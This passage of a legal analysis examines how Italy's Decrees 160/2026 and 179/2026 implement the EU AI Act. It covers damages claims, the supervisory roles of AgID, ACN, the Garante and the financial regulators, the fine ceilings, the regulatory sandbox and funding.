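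Companies can be liable too, under Legislative Decree 231/2001, which covers certain crimes committed in an organisation's interest. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* also lists the unlawful spreading of deepfakes among the AI offences the decree newly covers. But at the same meeting on 4 August, the cabinet approved a bill to revise the decree. According to the account published by ANCE, a company would be liable only if its failure to adopt or properly apply a suitable compliance system had caused the offence. If Parliament passes the bill, prosecutors may find it harder to hold a company liable under Article 437-bis.

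### Damages claims

Someone who sues over harm caused by AI normally has to prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused the harm. Causation is often difficult to prove because the evidence is inside a system that the claimant cannot examine. Decree 160 lets a claimant ask the court to order access to technical documents, including those on risk management and human oversight. If the defendant disobeys, the judge can take this into account when deciding what has been proved. The decree also introduces a presumption that a breach of the rules caused the harm.

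If a company skipped a required safety test on an AI system that guides a machine, and the machine injured a worker, the worker would still have to show the breach and the injury, but not how the missing test led to the machine's movement. The government says the presumption lightens the burden of proof without removing it entirely. Individuals can also sue in a court near their home and claim directly against the defendant's insurer.

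The government justified these rules partly by pointing to the gap left when the EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. That proposal contained a similar right to evidence and a similar presumption, so Italy has adopted much of what the EU gave up. Ministers also said that the decree imposes no new substantive duties on businesses. That is accurate, but a company with poor records will be in a weaker position in court than before, so many will probably keep more documentation.

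### Decree 179/2026 and the unused delegation

Decree 179 is dated 7 October 2026 and appeared in issue no. 234 of the Gazzetta Ufficiale on 8 October. It took effect on 23 October, as the health news site Quotidiano Sanità reported in *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026). The delegation expired on 10 October, but the decree was in time because the deadline applies to when a decree is issued, not when it takes effect.

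The timing fits poorly with the urgency Ciriani had invoked in July. Parliament had to begin without four opinions so that the rules could take effect quickly, yet the government then took 65 days from final approval to publication. The delay mattered in practice because the AI Act's stricter rule on independent supervision took effect on 2 August, and Italy went almost twelve weeks without a designated authority that met it. For the last 23 days of that period, the police already had their new powers under Decree 160. The Garante could still act under data protection law, but it was not yet the market surveillance authority for police AI.

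The delegation in Article 16 of Law 132/2025, on the data and methods used to train AI, had the same deadline. Both drafts cited only Article 24 as their legal basis, and no separate decree on training data followed, so the Article 16 delegation appears to have lapsed unused.

Decree 179 nonetheless covers part of its subject matter. Article 49 of the draft added training data, algorithms and mathematical methods to the business information that the industrial property code protects as trade secrets, if they meet the code's existing conditions. The published decree keeps this extension, according to Studio Cataldi. The extension helps AI developers protect their methods from competitors, but it does not settle what rights people or companies have when a developer trains a system on their data. It also carries some legal risk. It may exceed the delegation that the government cited, because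 trade secrets in AI training are much closer to Article 16 than to the subjects listed in Article 24.

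## How the division of authority works under Decree 179/2026 (in force since 23 October 2026)

Decree 179/2026 keeps AgID and ACN as the national AI authorities, gives them the procedures and fines that Law 132/2025 lacked, and makes the Garante a supervisor under the AI Act for the first time. The decree has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), a digest of an article in the financial daily Il Sole 24 Ore. The draft the cabinet approved in June had 51. Studio Cataldi's commentary on the published decree follows the draft's numbering for Articles 3 to 17, which cover the authorities and most of their powers, so the extra articles probably come later. The procedural details and fine amounts given here come from that draft, Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo*, and the published wording may differ.

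### What the authorities can enforce now

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July amendment to the AI Act, postponed most duties on high-risk systems. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

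*AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii* (Fabi, 2026) explains that the transparency duties on chatbots and AI-generated content still took effect in August 2026. *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?* (Tremolada, 2026) describes two more changes that came on 2 December. The EU banned AI systems used to create sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material, and the grace period for marking synthetic content ended for providers whose systems were on the market before August.

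ACN can therefore act now against banned practices and missing labels, but it cannot yet use the AI Act's high-risk rules to make a company fix a biased hiring tool. It probably cannot fine anyone for conduct that ended before 23 October 2026, because Italian law allows administrative fines only under a law in force at the time of the breach.

The July amendment also moved some supervision to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some fields, including law enforcement and finance. ACN therefore cannot supervise many of the most popular chatbots, although chatbot transparency is one of the few requirements it could otherwise enforce before December 2027.

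### How AgID designates a notified body

The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, so a testing firm that wants to certify biometric systems can already apply to AgID. The firm describes the checks it wants to carry out and the types of AI it is competent to assess. It attaches an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other evidence. AgID may use Italy's national accreditation body, Accredia, to help with the assessment.

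AgID must establish that the firm meets the conditions in Article 31 of the AI Act. These include independence from the companies whose systems it will check, enough competent staff, confidentiality and liability insurance. If the firm passes, AgID notifies the Commission and the other member states. The firm may start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if it applied without an accreditation certificate.

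AgID then monitors the firm through regular and extraordinary audits, which also cover any subcontractors and subsidiaries that do part of the work. The firm pays for the audits. If AgID finds a serious shortcoming, it must hear the firm before restricting, suspending or withdrawing the designation. Under the June draft, AgID can also fine the firm up to €3 million or 1.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

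The overlap with data protection law is small here. If the firm uses personal data to test a client's system, the Garante supervises that processing, while AgID remains responsible for assessing whether the firm is fit to certify. Demand for certification may be low, because the AI Act lets providers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance. The main exceptions are biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check.

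### How ACN handles a case

Suppose that in 2028 a rejected job applicant suspects that a company's recruitment software marks women down. The applicant can complain to ACN, which must open a case unless the complaint is manifestly unfounded. ACN can also open a case after a report of a serious incident, on a referral from another authority or on its own initiative.

ACN's powers come from the AI Act and the EU's general market surveillance regulation (Regulation 2019/1020). It can demand documentation and training data, inspect a software company's premises without notice, and obtain a copy of the company's product under a false identity to test it. It has similar powers over real-world trials of AI systems that are not yet on sale.

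If the software does not comply with the rules, ACN orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not do so, ACN can ban or restrict the software in Italy. ACN must then inform the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the other states must restrict the software too. ACN can also act when a provider has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk, or when a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

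Before fining a company, ACN notifies it of the charges. ACN then issues a reasoned decision and publishes an extract on its website. It can withhold the company's name if publication would be disproportionately harmful or would endanger cybersecurity or a criminal investigation. For a minor breach, ACN can instead order the company to stop or, if the breach is already over, publish a statement naming the company responsible. A company that ignores an order to stop faces the normal fine increased by up to a third, though the overall ceiling still applies. It also cannot close the case early by paying a reduced amount, as Italian law allows for many other administrative fines.

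ACN can separately examine whether the employer followed the instructions and had a competent person overseeing the software, while the Garante can examine whether the employer used applicants' data lawfully and whether it left the decision entirely to a machine. Breaching the data protection rules on automated decisions carries a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, much more than the AI decree provides for employers. Both authorities could fine the employer over the same hiring round. In its 2022 *bpost* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice accepted two sets of proceedings over the same facts if they pursue complementary aims, the authorities coordinate them, and the combined penalty is proportionate. Whether both fines survive in court therefore depends partly on cooperation between ACN and the Garante.

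The draft leaves the detailed rules on how ACN inspects and orders corrections to a regulation that the prime minister adopts on ACN's proposal. This matters for the dispute over ACN's independence because it gives the prime minister a say in how ACN investigates ministries, though not the power to decide individual cases.

### The fines

The Governo italiano draft sets the following ceilings. The higher of the two amounts applies, except for small firms.

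| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Duties of providers of high-risk systems, including reporting serious incidents | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of authorised representatives, who act in the EU for foreign providers | €12 million or 2% |
| Duties of importers | €10 million or 2% |
| False, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
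| Duties of distributors | €7 million or 1% |
| Transparency duties | €5 million or 1.5% |
| Duties of notified bodies | €3 million or 1.5% |
| Duties of organisations that use high-risk systems | €1 million or 0.5% |

AgID fines notified bodies and anyone who gives it misleading information in its own procedures. The market surveillance authorities impose the other fines, each in its own field.

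The AI Act sets a single ceiling of €15 million or 3% for most of the duties in the middle and lower part of the table. Italy has set lower ceilings for everyone except providers. It is reasonable to treat a distributor more leniently than the company that designed a system, but the ceiling for users is very low. An employer with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €1 million for letting a hiring tool run without proper human oversight, but up to €7.5 million for misleading ACN about it, so it would at least have a strong reason to cooperate.

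For small and medium-sized companies and start-ups, the lower of the two amounts is the ceiling. A start-up that sells a high-risk system and has a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000. The draft also halves the ceilings for individuals.

The AI Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The draft applies to public authorities that use AI, and its articles on penalties neither exempt them nor set special amounts. ACN could therefore probably fine a ministry up to the fixed ceilings, though a ceiling based on turnover makes little sense for a body that sells nothing. An order to stop using the system would have more effect than a fine, which would mostly move money from one part of the state to another.

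### Banks, insurers and regulated products

The three financial supervisors have the same kinds of power as ACN, but only over high-risk AI directly connected with financial services. The explanatory report published by the Senato della Repubblica assigns systems that assess creditworthiness to the Bank of Italy and systems that price life and health insurance to IVASS. These are the only two financial uses on the AI Act's current high-risk list, so CONSOB has a formal role but apparently no type of high-risk system to supervise yet.

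When a bank uses its own credit-scoring model, the Bank of Italy can demand the documentation, inspect the bank, order corrections and impose fines under its usual banking procedure. A customer can also complain about a breach of the AI Act to the existing out-of-court dispute body for banking, if the bank participates in it. ACN supervises the bank's hiring software, because recruitment is not a financial service.

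The division is less clear when the bank buys the scoring model from a software company. The draft makes the Bank of Italy responsible for high-risk systems used in lending, but gives it the AI Act's powers only over the financial institutions it supervises. The Bank of Italy could tell the bank to stop using the model, but ACN would probably have to make the software company fix it. The two authorities would need to agree on what was wrong. The draft requires them to cooperate but does not specify whose assessment prevails if they disagree.

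In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Garante can therefore also examine the same model under data protection law, even when a bank employee formally signs the loan refusal.

Italy already has administrations responsible for the safety of products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. They must tell ACN when a product they are checking appears to contain AI covered by the Act, and then supervise it jointly with ACN. ACN can use their local offices, as well as the customs agency and the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police. Joint supervision is sensible because a fault in a surgical robot may come from the software, the mechanics or both, and neither authority could easily find it alone.

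### The Garante and the police

The government's August summary of the Garante's new area of authority was incomplete, and Studio Cataldi's list of biometrics, emotion recognition and justice is also inexact.

According to the Senato della Repubblica report, the draft's reference to Article 74(8) of the AI Act means that the Garante supervises all the high-risk systems that Annex III lists under law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It also supervises biometric systems, including emotion recognition, but only when they are used for those purposes. The Garante therefore supervises a program that helps detectives assess the reliability of evidence, even if it involves no biometrics, while ACN supervises emotion recognition in a shop.

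When the police use facial recognition software to look for a wanted person in a railway station, with judicial authorisation under Decree 160/2026, the Garante supervises the system under the AI Act. It can demand documentation, order corrections and stop the police from using the system. The Garante is also responsible for data protection in police work, so one investigation can cover both sets of rules. This avoids the duplication in the hiring and credit cases, but a second authority is less likely to catch a mistake by the Garante.

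If a supermarket bought the same software to recognise shoplifters, ACN would supervise it under the AI Act and the Garante under data protection law. ACN also has a role in police use of AI, because the Garante's new powers cover only high-risk systems. If the police use an ordinary office chatbot, for example, the draft requires ACN and the Garante to cooperate.

It is somewhat unclear whether the decree lets the Garante enforce the AI Act's limits on police use of real-time facial recognition before December 2027. Those limits already apply, but the Garante's remit depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which do not yet apply. The Garante is the obvious authority to enforce the limits, and it can already rely on data protection law, but an explicit provision in the decree would have been safer.

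### Coordination and conflicts

The authorities coordinate mainly through written agreements. AgID and all the market surveillance authorities must sign agreements on sharing information and responding quickly to serious incidents. The coordination committee at the prime minister's office can issue common guidelines for these agreements. ACN and AgID must inform the committee when they begin negotiating one.

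Only disputes over regulated products have a specific procedure. If ACN and a product-safety administration both claim a case, or both decline it, the enterprise ministry convenes a technical meeting to help them settle it. The June draft has no equivalent for disputes between ACN and either the Garante or the Bank of Italy. The committee could not easily fill this gap, since the Garante is not a member and the committee's guidelines concern agreements, not individual cases. The authorities would have to negotiate, and a company that received contradictory orders would probably have to challenge one of them in court.

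The committee may also set a common direction for the guidance that the financial supervisors issue about AI. This could spare banks conflicting advice, but it is an odd role for a body at the prime minister's office, because those supervisors are meant to be independent of the government.

### The regulatory sandbox

The coordination committee sets priorities for the sandbox that AgID and ACN run together and decides the order in which companies enter, with preference for small companies and start-ups. An operational group with equal numbers from the two agencies checks applications, selects projects, approves the test plans and monitors the tests. The group can bring in universities. CNR, the national research council, can carry out independent technical checks.

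Other administrations may attend the group's meetings when a project concerns their field. An invitation of this kind does not give the Garante the involvement that the AI Act requires when a project uses personal data. For example, a start-up testing a diagnostic tool on patient records needs the Garante's view before the test begins, or it may leave the sandbox with a product it cannot lawfully use.

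### Training and employment

The decree also covers AI in schools, the professions, the workplace, health care and public administration. The government's June press release, Consiglio dei Ministri's *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (2026), calls training the enabling condition of the national AI strategy. The decree provides €100 million to train teachers, according to Zazoom's *Il decreto sull’intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026). AI may not decide who is hired, disciplined or dismissed, according to Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026). However, the final text does not treat screening candidates as a hiring decision.

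### Money, staff and the remaining rules

The Italian government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the technical report on the draft decree's costs, concludes that the decree's provisions have no financial effects. This is plausible for the financial supervisors, since they already inspect banks' and insurers' risk models and have their own sources of income. It is harder to believe for ACN, which must cover fields as different as recruitment, education and medical software, and for the Garante, which told the government in July that its funds were already too small.

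The draft does give the agencies some income. Notified bodies pay for AgID's audits, and companies whose products fail an inspection may have to pay for ACN's work. Fines imposed by AgID and ACN pass through the state budget and return to the agencies, mainly to fund their AI tasks. But ACN must hire and train inspectors before they can find a breach, and the income arrives only after that. Relying on fines may also encourage an agency to choose cases likely to bring large fines over those that matter most to the people affected.

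Postponing the high-risk rules makes the government's claim more credible for 2027, when there will be relatively little to inspect. The claim becomes much less credible from December 2027, when ACN and the Garante take on most of the Annex III list at once. Finding permanent staff with the right skills takes time, so a budget increase then would come late.

Italy is only partly to blame for the number of authorities, because the AI Act's rules on finance and policing made a single supervisor for everything unrealistic. Italy did choose to separate AgID's role from ACN's, though the Act would have allowed one body to do both. This separation adds little work for companies in practice, since few will deal with both agencies outside the sandbox. A company that sells similar software to employers, banks and the police faces a more serious burden and may have to explain it to three authorities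 with different procedures.

Much of the system also depends on further rules. Under the draft, AgID writes its own procedure for fines, and ACN's director general sets the procedure for complaints. The two directors general jointly regulate access to the sandbox. Besides the regulation on ACN's inspections, the prime minister must adopt a decree on how to calculate the inspection costs that companies pay. The draft sets a ninety-day deadline, which would fall on 21 January 2027.
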